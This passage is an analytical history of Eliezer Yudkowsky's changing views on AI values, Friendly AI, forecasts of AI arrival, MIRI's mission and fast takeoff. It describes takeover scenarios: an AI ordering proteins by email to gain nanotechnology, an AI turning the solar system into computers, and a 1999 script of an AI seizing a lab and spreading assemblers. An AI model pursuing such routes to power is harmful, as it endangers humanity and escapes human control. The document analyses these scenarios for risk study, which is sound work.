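The reader who quoted the older wording said that most of Yudkowsky's important writing on AI seemed to be old, and asked which ideas he had abandoned and what had replaced them.

### The belief that a superintelligence would find the right values

Yudkowsky comes closest to explaining what he disavowed and why in his September 2008 posts, first published on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He names his past selves by year in these posts, as if they were separate people. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he reconstructs how "Eliezer1997" convinced himself that creating a superintelligence was right, whatever goals its makers gave it.

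The argument starts from the possibility that life has no meaning, in which case every outcome is worth zero. If the probability of this is *p*, the expected value of an action is *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *V*, where *V* is the action's value if life does have meaning. The first term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice, and one may as well act as though life has meaning. Humans have failed to discover that meaning, so they need a superintelligence to do it. Under this argument, the possibility that the superintelligence would exterminate humanity is no reason not to build it, because either extermination is the right thing to do or nothing is right.

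The cancellation is valid, and as Yudkowsky points out, it would work equally well if every outcome were worth 100 instead of zero. His mistake was to assume, without noticing, that a reason able to compel any mind whatsoever is the same thing humans mean by "right". Without that assumption, it is also possible that some things really do matter to people and a superintelligence is indifferent to them.

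Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Say there is a 10% chance that nothing matters, a 60% chance that any superintelligence would find what matters and pursue it, and a 30% chance that it wouldn't. Building one is worth 100 in the second case and −1,000 in the third, compared with not building it. The expected value of building it is 60 − 300, or −240. If the third case is left out, the expected value is positive no matter how the probability is divided between the other two.

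A reader explained why intelligence alone doesn't determine which values a mind pursues by imagining two identical superintelligences. In one of them, a gnome at the start of the decision procedure changes "maximize value" to "minimize value". The two would be equally intelligent but do opposite things.

Yudkowsky says he made this mistake even though he was good at finding flaws, a skill he used only on other people's positions. He had also excused himself from defining "intelligence" or "morality" carefully, reasoning that earlier researchers had misused definitions. Above all, he blames himself for thinking that calling an idea his "best guess" excused anything. He writes that you can think with vague ideas while you look for better ones, but you can't build a superintelligence on them.

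He had also called his forecasts "best guesses", both the technology dates in the *Plan* and the Institute's forecast of 2008 or 2010. His criticism doesn't apply directly to these, because a planner needs some estimate of when things will happen, and a wrong year does little harm unless someone uses it to justify building something dangerous before anyone understands it, as the *Plan* did with the nanotechnology date.

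On the Singularity page, Yudkowsky gives his revised view that a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with. He compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't want people killed. The goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may therefore determine the future. This reverses his earlier view of values but leaves his view of takeoff unchanged. It also makes the speed of takeoff more important. If an AI with bad goals improved slowly, people might have time to notice and correct it, but in a hard takeoff they would probably get one attempt.

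### Friendliness as a contingency plan

Yudkowsky moved from one view to the other in stages. He describes the start of the change in a post that the LessWrong repost *[SEQ RERUN] That Tiny Note of Discord* dates to 23 September 2008. In 2000 it occurred to him that people might believe they had preferences even if life was meaningless, and that they would then have a motive to oppose his project. He began working on how to give an AI a morality that would cover this case. He first included "Friendly AI" in his plans as a precaution against an event he thought unlikely.

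He recalls in the next post how this precaution let him retreat without admitting he had been wrong. He could grant a 10% chance that his old view was mistaken, then a 20% chance, and never had to give it up all at once. By 2001 he had abandoned the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, couldn't be dangerous. His whole strategy had rested on that assumption, yet the strategy hardly changed. He still wanted to rush ahead with his best current idea. He went over his old arguments against restricting technology, and the Institute planned to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

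Messages from the time support this. The steps Yudkowsky listed for Samantha Atkins in January 2001 didn't include finding out whether the project was safe to start.

A reader of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), written in June of the same year, would not have guessed that Yudkowsky regarded friendliness as a precaution. The paper said that what was at stake was "simply, the future of humanity", and that the harm from failure could be arbitrarily large. It also discussed an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing material, killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky could describe the catastrophe well before the end of 2002, but by his own later account he did not feel that it could happen to him.

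The 2008 account also differs from the note on the *Plan* about why Yudkowsky gave up the idea of a huge open-source project. In the 2008 account, he recalls this as the one change of strategy he made after he stopped thinking AI was harmless. In the note, he wrote that a seed AI might need fewer resources, and didn't mention danger. He may have had both reasons, but if the one in the note was the main one, discovering that AI could be dangerous changed his plans even less than he remembers.

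He concludes from this that, in general, it is far better to admit one huge mistake than many little ones. Each small change of opinion lets a person patch the argument for their existing plan, and none is big enough to make them ask whether the plan still makes sense. A commenter objected that people may keep old strategies because doing so often works, since a new fact seldom requires anyone to throw out everything they believe.

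The commenter has a point about beliefs, since someone who gets the evidence gradually should move from 10% to 20% gradually. Yudkowsky's mistake was in how he acted on the numbers. Under the *Plan*'s rule for choosing between actions, a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone should have counted as much as a 10% chance that nanotechnology would. But he had built his whole schedule around the danger from nanotechnology, and he barely changed it to account for the danger from AI.

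### Writing code before knowing how

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky explains what finally ended his attachment to the old plan. In 2002 he had put a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* online, and a reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that his picture of AI looked much like his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for human engineers to understand while they built it. By 2008 he considered this an excuse, and compared it to thinking that a flying machine needs feathers because one can't imagine a design unlike a bird.

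He then tried to write a science-fiction story around a physical effect that forces a certain outcome without any mind behind it. Until then he had contrasted human intelligence with natural selection. That effect gave him a third example, and he saw that each of the three was an "optimization process", which pushes the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

An AI of this sort uses a model to predict the results of each action and a function to score them, then picks actions that lead to high scores. With a different scoring function, the same machinery would steer towards different results, so nothing in it favours good ones. Until Yudkowsky saw this, he thought of friendliness as something to include "just to be sure".

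Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 design would certainly have wiped out humanity, and pointlessly. To the extent that the design was coherent, it would have filled everything within reach with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He doesn't explain the steps, but the result makes sense for a machine whose goal is to serve a meaning it has yet to discover. It would gather whatever might be useful for any purpose, and if there were no meaning to find, it would never do anything else.

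*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 30 September 2008) places this realization in late 2002. Yudkowsky writes that he "hadn't been updating" for six years. He then decided he had to stop and say he wasn't ready to write code. This was hard because AI researchers gave credit to people who had code, or who at least said they needed only money to start writing it, and there was little status in trying to work out what one didn't know.

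Yudkowsky partly blames the enthusiasm for technology he grew up with. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls his father saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the writer Jerry Pournelle argued against predictions that the Earth would soon run out of resources. He always wore a seat belt because he understood that he could die, but he thought of the future as indestructible. He believed that if humanity survived nanotechnology, the intelligence explosion would follow, and the resulting AI would be too smart to go wrong.

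In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky explains that he would not make his confession easier by claiming to have almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also would not excuse himself on the grounds that he never had any code to run, because he had fully intended to write it.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that the new policy was also risky. He thought anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably overlook important things. He also expected the work to take longer than building the first powerful AI, in which case someone less careful would finish first. The *Plan* had made the same kind of argument, with nanotechnology as the competitor. Yudkowsky replied that making an AI friendly was part of the problem of making an AI, with the unstable solutions ruled out.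 He wrote that to see what the problem required, you had to put your rivals and "the ticking clock" out of your mind.

This reply doesn't show that there is plenty of time. If Legg was right about the rivals, a careful team could still finish too late. Yudkowsky's policy makes sense if a rushed attempt would almost certainly end in disaster, because hurrying would then gain nothing. He believed it would, while Legg evidently gave a rushed attempt better odds, though neither gave a probability.

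### What became of the dates, the nanotechnology forecast and the hard takeoff

Yudkowsky published these posts in 2008, the year for which he had forecast the Singularity. He wrote thousands of words in them about his early mistakes but never mentioned the forecast.

He did, however, abandon his main reason for the forecast. In January 2001 he expected the Singularity so early chiefly because he thought he had worked out how to build the AI himself. By the end of 2002 he had concluded that he didn't know how. That left little basis for the Institute's forecast for its own AI, and it made the wider forecast, which allowed for other groups, much weaker. This is an inference from comparing the 2001 message with the 2008 post, and Yudkowsky doesn't draw it in the posts.

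Yudkowsky also drops the grounds for his older date, 2025, without mentioning the year. He had reached that date in 1996 using Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, but he writes on his Singularity page that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law."

In a comment under the LessWrong post *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, the writer, apparently Yudkowsky, goes further. He describes anything from before about 2003 as "me as a kid", and adds that at that age he was "young enough to proclaim AI timelines or whatevs". He dismisses announcing dates as immature, but doesn't say whether the dates were too early, or why.

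It is also unclear whether the change of mind in late 2002 made Yudkowsky any less hurried. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted a message from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky explained why the Institute worked on AI and not on enhancing human intelligence. He wrote that hardly anyone was willing to pay for enhancement, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking." The commenter couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after his realization. If it was after, he had stopped trusting his design but still thought time was short.

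Yudkowsky stopped arguing that the threat of nanoweapons justified rushing to build superintelligence, but he did not retract his forecast for nanotechnology. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he recalls that he didn't want to slow down in case nanoweapons arrived first, and answers that good reasons for haste don't change the facts. If nobody knows how to build a safe AI, a deadline doesn't make it possible. This is true whether nanoweapons were due in 2010 or 2100, so his argument didn't require him to revisit the date. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he writes of a time when he "acknowledged" that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, a word that suggests he still thought it could.

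Nanotechnology's role in his argument had already changed by then. In a five-minute talk from 2007, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold and emails a DNA sequence to a company, which mails back the finished protein. The proteins assemble into a machine that builds further machines, and "a few days later" the AI has full molecular nanotechnology. In the *Plan*, AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, but in the talk an AI acquires nanotechnology almost as soon as it is smart enough to seek it. He gave no reason for the change and didn't mention that he had once expected nanotechnology to come first.

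The same talk shows that he still believed in a very fast takeoff. He compared the first improvement in intelligence to the moment when a pen balanced on its end begins to tip. Only his timing had become vague, as he now expected the technologies that would start the process "sometime in the next few decades". He did not retract the fast takeoff claim in 2008 because he still held it. Soon after the autobiographical posts, he defended it at length against Robin Hanson in an exchange later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

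### Housekeeping or brand control

A simple case for the blanket labels is that Yudkowsky had published a great deal as a teenager, people kept finding it, and he no longer agreed with much of it. A line on the homepage was an easy way to warn them. He probably did not add the labels to protect his reputation, since he later said publicly that his first design would have exterminated humanity.

The commenter who described the warning on the *Principles* took a less charitable view. He wrote that Yudkowsky had condemned, deleted or refused to release a great deal of excellent work, including short introductions on the Institute's website and the early essay *Algernon's Law*, and that "this is brand control." He was an admirer. *Creating Friendly AI* had drawn him into the subject, and he thought nobody could properly understand Yudkowsky's later proposals without it. He complained that good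 ideas were being lost, but didn't accuse Yudkowsky of hiding failed predictions. Another commenter in the same discussion, who had also published plenty of now-outdated writing, agreed that Yudkowsky's early work was obsolete, but knew people at the Institute who found important points in *Creating Friendly AI* that nobody had made elsewhere.

Some of his examples are stronger than others. Deleting an essay, unlike labeling it, prevents people from checking what its author used to think, though copies of the *Plan* and the *Principles* are now on an outside archive of old text files. The Institute also didn't enforce the labels. After changing its name, it reissued *Creating Friendly AI* with no warning on the title page or in the preface, even though, under the rule on Yudkowsky's homepage, "a different person" had written it.

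The labels are a problem even if they are entirely sincere. An author who disowns everything before a certain year disowns his failed forecasts along with ideas he still holds, and he can later reclaim the ideas without answering for the forecasts. On the day *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* appeared, a commenter named Cormac asked how much, "in Bayesian terms", Yudkowsky's gross past failures had reduced his confidence in his current thinking. They ought to have reduced it somewhat. The Yudkowsky who was sure in 2001 that 2050 was absurd shared many habits of thought with the one who wrote the homepage, and calling his earlier self someone else makes it easy to skip the calculation. Ben Garfinkel later complained, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, that Yudkowsky hadn't acknowledged such mistakes. This complaint is strongest here, because the 2008 posts acknowledge so many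 others.

Yudkowsky's own explanation for all this, given in the posts themselves, is that he can't stand to read his old writing. "Don't ask me to read my old writings; that's too much pain," he says in one, and in another he admits that people who were there have already had to correct his memory. Applying one label to everything before 2002 spared him from rereading it to sort the true claims from the false. A desire to control his image might also explain the label, but his own explanation is more ordinary.

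## After 2002: plans to build AI are dropped and dates are withheld, then given again

The Singularity Institute was founded to build a seed AI, but by the end of 2002 Yudkowsky had concluded that he wasn't ready to write one. The Institute stayed open without publishing a new date. It dropped its programming project but kept looking for programmers, and it took about ten more years to move building an AI from the first line of its mission to the last. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky stopped giving years for the arrival of AI. He began to mention them again in 2017, but with so many reservations that each one needs careful reading before it is counted as a forecast.

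### Flare and the search for programmers

The programming project was a new computer language, Flare. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had listed it as a component technology of a seed AI, but warned that its purpose might not become clear until later, when a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) would begin to optimize itself. In *PROJ: Flare*, a message of 16 July 2001, he wrote that the Institute wanted the language because AI required certain features and because programmers needed more powerful tools in general. About a week later, in *Fwd: flare announcement*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced the formal launch, with Dmitriy Myshkin in charge.

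The Singularity Institute (2001) explained that dialects of the older language Lisp represent both programs and their data as lists. Flare would represent both as XML, a text format that puts every item between labelled tags. Anyone can add a new tag inside an item without disturbing its existing contents. For example, an AI could tag each piece of its own code with a record of how often that piece had failed, and check the record before rewriting it. In KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky promised that Flare would let an AI "introspect and tinker" with its own source code, as a seed AI must.

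The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) has a foreword headed "Earth needs Flare" and predicts that people will use the language to solve problems they couldn't realistically solve in any other. Flare was still only a design, and the team hoped to write the first line of code in late August. Adrian Tymes, a mailing-list reader, had already complained that Yudkowsky's *Plan* credited Flare with solving problems when nobody could see its specifications. Brian Atkins answered that only documents on the Institute's site were sure to be up to date.

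In *Milestones for GISAI*, named after the Institute's AI design at the time, Yudkowsky (2001) called Flare necessary but not the whole of AI. The first milestone for the AI itself was for its parts to work separately. The next was for them to work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought that the programmers had worked out in full detail beforehand. Two months later, he put the peak of his forecast at 2008 to 2010.

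Flare ended in 2003, according to the Timelines chronology. *Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopedia entry that a blogger copied, explains that the Institute turned to the problem of Friendly AI. This is weak evidence for the motive, but it fits what Yudkowsky later wrote about his change of mind in late 2002.

The design papers went out of date about as quickly. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* superseded the 2001 design within a year, and Yudkowsky later withdrew *Levels* as a guide to building anything. In 2004 he published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a new proposal that an AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He wrote that its information was current as of May and joked that it "should not become dreadfully obsolete until late June", when he planned to have an unexpected insight.

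Even so, the Institute kept recruiting. A page from about 2002, *So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer*, warned that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Those who fell short could donate money or compete for a few ordinary programming jobs. The page also said that the team would probably work in Java, a widely used commercial language. One reader compared this to announcing a time machine and then buying the parts at a discount store. Using Java would also make Flare unnecessary.

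Yudkowsky later explained that he had chosen Java because he wanted a fast, thoroughly debugged language other than C++, and had expected Java to fit when coding began in a few years. He added a laugh at the words "a few years". By then he thought that anyone able to write an AI could write it in C, one of the oldest languages still in wide use, because AI wasn't a coding problem.

He still expected a very small team to do it. When someone suggested hiring from Google, Intel and IBM, he answered that this was not nearly high-end enough, and that he wanted winners of mathematical olympiads and people of similar talent. In early 2000 he had thought a true mind was too complex for any one project, so his estimate of the workforce required had shrunk from an industry to a handful of people. This makes a date harder to estimate, because outsiders can graph an industry's progress from its products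 and prices, while a small team's success may depend on a single idea that could come at any time or not at all.

Yudkowsky was still preparing to build an AI in April 2003, when he wrote in an update that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. The book presumably became the long series of essays he finished in 2009.

### The mission statements

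American nonprofits state their main purpose on their tax forms. The Institute changed the wording of its statement three times between its founding and 2013, according to the Timelines chronology.

| First used | Stated purpose | Place of the Institute's own AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | To create a Friendly, self-improving AI | The whole purpose |
| 2007 | To develop safe, stable, self-modifying AI, support research and foster a research community | The first of several aims |
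| 2010 | To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, foster the community, and "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving" | A subject to study, with no promise to build |
| 2013 | To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, public awareness and advice | The last item, to do only "as necessary" |

The Institute's retreat from building AI was less steady than the wording suggests. In 2008, five years after cancelling Flare, the Institute gave a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source AI project under its research director, Ben Goertzel. Google paid for eleven interns to work on OpenCog that summer. The Institute then played the project down, and Goertzel stepped down as research director in 2010, the year the Institute added "theory" to its mission statement.

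Yudkowsky still planned to build AI after the 2010 wording. According to notes of a February 2011 conversation from Open Philanthropy (2011), a grant-making organisation, he planned to attend a conference to make contacts for a Friendly AI team "down the line". At around the same time, he told an interviewer that he would finish his book, study mathematics for at least a year, and then work out the decision theory of a mind that can modify itself. After that he would implement it and run the AI. He didn't say how long the last two steps would take. The Institute's June 2012 post *Building toward a Friendly AI team* called hosting such a team a key part of its strategy, but didn't treat this as obviously the right path.

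Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director from 2011 to 2015, described the 2013 wording as a compromise between himself and Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser hoped the Institute would never need to build an AI, while Yudkowsky usually spoke as though it or a very similar group would have to. The words "as necessary" were compatible with both views, so the new mission doesn't show that either man had changed his mind.

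The Institute's own material did not always reflect its change of plans. In September 2021, an editor marked the AI Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* entry as needing an update because it still described the Institute as trying to build a seed AI.

In 2023 the Institute, by then called MIRI, turned to policy. It had set out to create a smarter-than-human AI, but its first priority was now an international agreement to halt progress towards one. Public communication came second and research third. In April 2024 it launched a team to work on the technical side of regulation, and that June its team studying the mathematical foundations of AI agents left to work independently.

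### Whether a new mission is a new forecast

The Institute's 2001 forecast combined a plan with a prediction, because it gave a year for the Institute's own AI. But the Institute could stop building AI and still believe that someone else would finish one in 2010.

An organisation's mission gives some evidence about the dates it expects. Let *A* be the time until someone builds a dangerous AI, and *R* the time a careful team needs to work out a safe one. Trying to build the safe one first makes sense only if *R* is shorter than *A*. An organisation that abandons this plan has probably decided that *R* is longer than *A*, but outsiders can't tell from the decision alone which estimate it revised.

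In late 2002 Yudkowsky revised *R* because he discovered that he didn't know how to make an AI safe. This gave him little evidence about how soon other people would build an unsafe one. MIRI's explanation of its 2023 change involves both *R* and *A*. Its leaders wrote that they had grown more pessimistic about whether technical research would "have time to bear fruit". *R* had certainly grown, since Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, had reported in 2020 that the research MIRI started in 2017 had disappointing results. The phrase "have time" implies that *A* was not long enough to make up for this, but the explanation doesn't give *A* a value, so any specific year has to come from what MIRI's staff said about dates.

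### The bet on 2030

For more than a decade, Yudkowsky said very little about when advanced AI would arrive. His 2007 remark about "the next few decades" was typical. In a 2013 strategy discussion he mentioned approaching some AI project thirty years later, but only as an example of a plan he had no faith in. One of his readers recalled paying him $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if anyone ever built a superintelligence with the wrong goals and the world survived. That bet was about how dangerous such an AI would be and set no date for its arrival.

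The first date came in January 2017, when the economist Bryan Caplan agreed to bet with Yudkowsky on whether AI that isn't aligned with human values would end the world by the start of 2030. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, because nobody could collect after the world ended. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still walking on the Earth's surface at the start of 2030. Caplan reported in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had offered him such a bet until Greg Colburn did.

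Yudkowsky could have accepted $100 against a debt of $200 while thinking the world had a better than even chance of reaching 2030, because he has the use of the money for thirteen years. If he could earn 3% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $147, and he would come out ahead on average if the chance of having to pay was below 73%, which means a chance of doom above 27%. At 5.5%, the $100 would double and he would gain even if doom were impossible. Caplan therefore thought of it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan.

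Yudkowsky wasn't trying to make money from the bet. In a comment, he explained that in 2016 he had bet several thousand dollars that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and several thousand more that Donald Trump would not become president. He lost both bets, while Caplan had won every bet he made. Yudkowsky therefore jokingly proposed to use Caplan's luck by having him bet on the world's survival. He stressed that this didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", but said readers might still learn something from the fact that, when he imagined what to ask for, survival until 2030 "seemed like the most I could reasonably ask".

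So Yudkowsky chose 2030 by feel as a date for settling the bet, not as a prediction that the world will end by then, and if Caplan collects, that will refute very little. The remark about what he could reasonably ask does suggest that Yudkowsky thought a catastrophe within thirteen years was a real possibility. In 2001 he had expected AI far too early, but he lost the AlphaGo bet because he underestimated AI.

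### No fire alarm

Nine months later, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody should expect a clear signal that AI is near. The essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. The figure fell to 10% when two actors in the room pretended not to care, and when three real students sat together, five out of eight groups did nothing.

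Yudkowsky thinks people fail to act on signs of fire more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt the danger. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, but an alarm lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to handle the full range of human intellectual work, has no such alarm. People who say they will start on safety when it gets closer are waiting for a signal that it is acceptable to act, and that signal may never come.

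He also argued that scientists often think a key invention is decades away even five years before it appears. On the site MetaFilter, a reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Yudkowsky's own early forecasts support the objection. Both observations can be true, though, because if experts' estimates carry hardly any information about timing, some will be much too early and others much too late.

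Another reader showed how this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly. If you roll a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 after any number of failures, even just before the roll that succeeds. Likewise, if AI depended on a breakthrough with a constant 5% chance each year, a forecaster could correctly say "about 20 years" every year until it arrived. But a forecaster who was merely repeating a comfortable number would say the same thing, and nobody could tell the two apart by waiting.

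Yudkowsky refused to give a year in the essay because he wanted people to begin work without waiting to learn the date. This reversed the approach of the *Plan*, in which a date for nanotechnology determined what to do and how fast.

### Why computing power gives no date

In 2021, Yudkowsky made his fullest case against predicting when AI will arrive, in an imaginary dialogue about forecasts based on biology. He begins with Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book Yudkowsky had misremembered when he worked out the year 2008. Moravec studied the retina, the best-understood part of the nervous system, and scaled up to a figure of 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. He extended the curve of computing power, estimated that supercomputers would reach that figure in about 2010, and expected strong AI around then. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, close to his estimate, but strong AI did not arrive.

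Yudkowsky thinks the date when AI becomes possible depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power an AI would need at each level of knowledge. Available computing power rises steadily enough to graph. Knowledge also rises, but nobody knows how to measure it. AI becomes possible in the first year *t* when *C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)), where *C* is available computing power, *K* is knowledge and *R* is the power required given that knowledge. Moravec knew *C*, but his only value of *R* came from the brain, which evolution built by methods unlike any engineer's.

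Knowing *C* alone does little to predict when the lines cross. As an invented example, suppose computing power doubles every two years and better knowledge also halves the requirement every two years. If today's requirement is a thousand times the available computing power, the lines cross in about 10 years. If it is a billion times, they cross in about 30. If knowledge halves the requirement only every ten years, these figures become about 17 and 50, even though computing power grows at the same rate.

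In the dialogue, Moravec answers that even a 1,000-fold error would delay the date by only ten years. This is true if the only error is in the estimated size of the brain, but it doesn't help if no one knows what program to run. Yudkowsky makes the same point with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI should have arrived when computers could draw 20 watts. A brain and an AI use energy differently, and he sees no reason to think they use computation alike.

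His main target was a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. It estimated how large a neural network would match the brain, how many examples would be needed to train it, and when the total computation would become affordable. The median estimate for that date was 2050. The report assumed that better methods halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, on this assumption, the methods of 2006 could reproduce the AI of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power. But in 2006 researchers could hardly train networks more than a few layers deep, and extra computing power didn't solve that problem.

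Yudkowsky wrote both sides of the dialogue, and at this point he left Open Philanthropy's reply blank because he couldn't predict it. A defender might say that the halving describes steady improvement on tasks machines can already do, and was never meant to cover the first solution of a new task. The figure could then still be right for known methods, but the defender would be conceding that the model leaves out the kind of discovery that Yudkowsky thinks the date depends on.

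The imaginary Open Philanthropy points out that Yudkowsky had inconsistently called the 2050 estimate both uninformative and predictably too late, since an uninformative number can't be wrong in a known direction. Yudkowsky granted that the objection had some merit and separated the two claims. He thinks the method tells us almost nothing, and he has other reasons for thinking the estimate is too late.

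He had used some of the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion in January 2001, when his argument about slow neurons and parallel hardware was one of his reasons to expect AI sooner. In 2021 he repeated the argument, including the spreadsheet, but he concluded only that an AI *could* need less computing power than a brain and no longer used the argument to estimate when AI would arrive.

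### His own early dates

Yudkowsky reluctantly includes himself among the forecasters who got this wrong, an acknowledgement missing from his 2008 posts. Muehlhauser had read a draft and reminded him that he had made predictions as a teenager too. In the finished text, Yudkowsky quotes his 1999 estimates of 2020 for a seed AI and "before 2015" for a nanotechnological war. He also mentions a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" and writes that the biological trick didn't work when he tried it as a teenager either.

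It is incomplete, however. Yudkowsky doesn't mention 2008, the year he favoured for longest. When an imaginary critic complains that the teenager gave no probability distribution, he answers that hardly anyone did in 1999 and that it would be unfair to apply later standards. But he gave probabilities for nanotechnology in the *Plan*, on 1 January 2000, and for the Singularity in October 2001. The October forecast met the later standard and still failed, and would have been a more instructive example than the one he chose.

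He also argues that his younger self was not completely foolish, because for all anyone knew in 1999, enough effort could have produced an AI by 2005. The right answer at the time, he writes, was "I don't know." That is a fair defense of the 2005 date, which was a target, but it doesn't excuse his claim at 22 that a Singularity in 2050 was absurd, since someone who doesn't know when AI will arrive can't rule out 2050.

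He thinks his old failures are grounds for some scepticism about his present views, but that a new argument should still be considered on its own merits. He objects to people who make a mistake in their youth and then treat everyone who disagrees with them as immature. He has noticed that events take longer than he expects, so he moves his private guesses a little later, though he doesn't give a number.

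### Years given again, with reservations

In 2021, Yudkowsky explained why he kept his guesses about dates private. "I consider naming particular years to be a cognitively harmful sort of activity," he wrote. He feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, and that thinking about dates was bad for people's mental health. A forecaster with the second worry might withhold even a date he trusted.

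Still, he acknowledged that his behaviour revealed a median "well before 2050". He also wrote that if the world ended through gradient descent, the method now used to train neural networks, it would probably do so before about 2040, and he put three question marks after the year. Neither statement gives a year in which he expects AI, since the first only bounds a median and the second is conditional, but together they show that he had a timeline. He advised readers to adopt plans that would work with two years' warning or less.

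One could object that a lack of knowledge should make a forecast wider, not remove it. Yudkowsky agrees that anyone who plans must be weighing some years more than others, but he denies that a wider forecast is always a later one. Suppose someone expresses great uncertainty by giving a median of 50,000 years from now and a constant chance each year. That implies only about a 1.4% chance of AI in the next thousand years, which is a very confident claim. So telling Yudkowsky to be less sure of himself does not by itself give him a reason to choose a later date.

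In the same text, he made a prediction that could be checked sooner. He suspected that simply enlarging the design of GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, would stop bringing improvement at about the level he imagined for a GPT-4. Models descended from that design have since gone far beyond GPT-4, partly through new training methods, which his prediction deliberately left out. Even so, he had again expected less of existing AI than it delivered.

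In March 2023 he responded to a proposed six-month pause in AI development with an article in *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. It called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, which governments would lower over the years as training methods improved. Lowering the ceiling follows directly from his 2021 argument, because if *R* falls as knowledge grows, any fixed ceiling will eventually be high enough for a dangerous AI. He gave no forecast, and the policy doesn't depend on one.

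He came closest to a forecast in an interview that the *Guardian* published in February 2024. If forced to give probabilities, he said, the time remaining to humanity looked more like five years than fifty, and it could be two years or ten. Two to ten years runs from 2026 to 2034, which is much nearer than "well before 2050". But unlike the range he gave in October 2001, this one had no stated chance of being wrong, and "could be" leaves room for dates on either side, so a catastrophe in 2040 would hardly refute him.

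In 2025 Yudkowsky again refused to give a date for superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that one can predict what a superintelligence built with present methods would do to humanity without being able to predict when someone will build it.

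## The belief in a fast takeoff: what was kept and what was softened

When Yudkowsky stopped naming years, he kept most of his account of what would follow the first successful seed AI. In 2025 he still thought a runaway gain in intelligence was likely. But his early belief combined claims about how fast the AI would improve, who would build it, what hardware it would need and how it would act on the physical world. He has held some of these much more firmly than others.

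### Five hours in January 2008

*The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes a hard takeoff hour by hour. Yudkowsky wrote it as a script for the Singularity he hoped for, not a forecast, and ended it by remarking that people ought to run things this way.

The preparations begin in July 2007. The Singularity Institute asks to use Planetary Computing Day, an imaginary custom in which people donate the planet's spare computing power to a charity on the eighth of each month. The organisers, all Singularitarians, agree. The Institute issues a press release announcing that it is testing an AI, without mentioning the Singularity. An opposing group denounces the test, but the debate went stale years ago.

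In the scenario, the AI starts running on 8 January 2008. At 9 AM Eastern time, it gets past some bottleneck and begins to rewrite itself wholesale, visible on one screen in one room. At 10 AM, it takes control of a small nanotechnology lab in the Institute's basement and makes an assembler, a machine that builds things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. By 11 AM, the assemblers are quietly multiplying throughout the atmosphere. At 2 PM, with "No time to panic," the Singularity occurs across the whole planet.

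The script contains four independent claims: the takeoff lasts hours, a single small project starts it, nanotechnology gives the AI its power over the physical world, and the world changes little beforehand. The script's only text for 1999 to 2007 is "Nothing much happens". Yudkowsky explained the same day that he meant no new technology big enough "to disturb the world order".

Yudkowsky had not yet made a fifth claim, that the AI would need little computing power, since he still had the Institute borrowing the whole planet's computers. He had added it by January 2001, when he thought a cluster of ordinary machines would be enough.

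Any of these claims could be true without the others. A slow takeoff could happen in a basement, and a fast one in a huge data centre in full public view. Because the script was a wish, its failure to come true in 2008 is no evidence against any of them. Later events can only test the versions that Yudkowsky went on to defend as beliefs.

### The brain in a box

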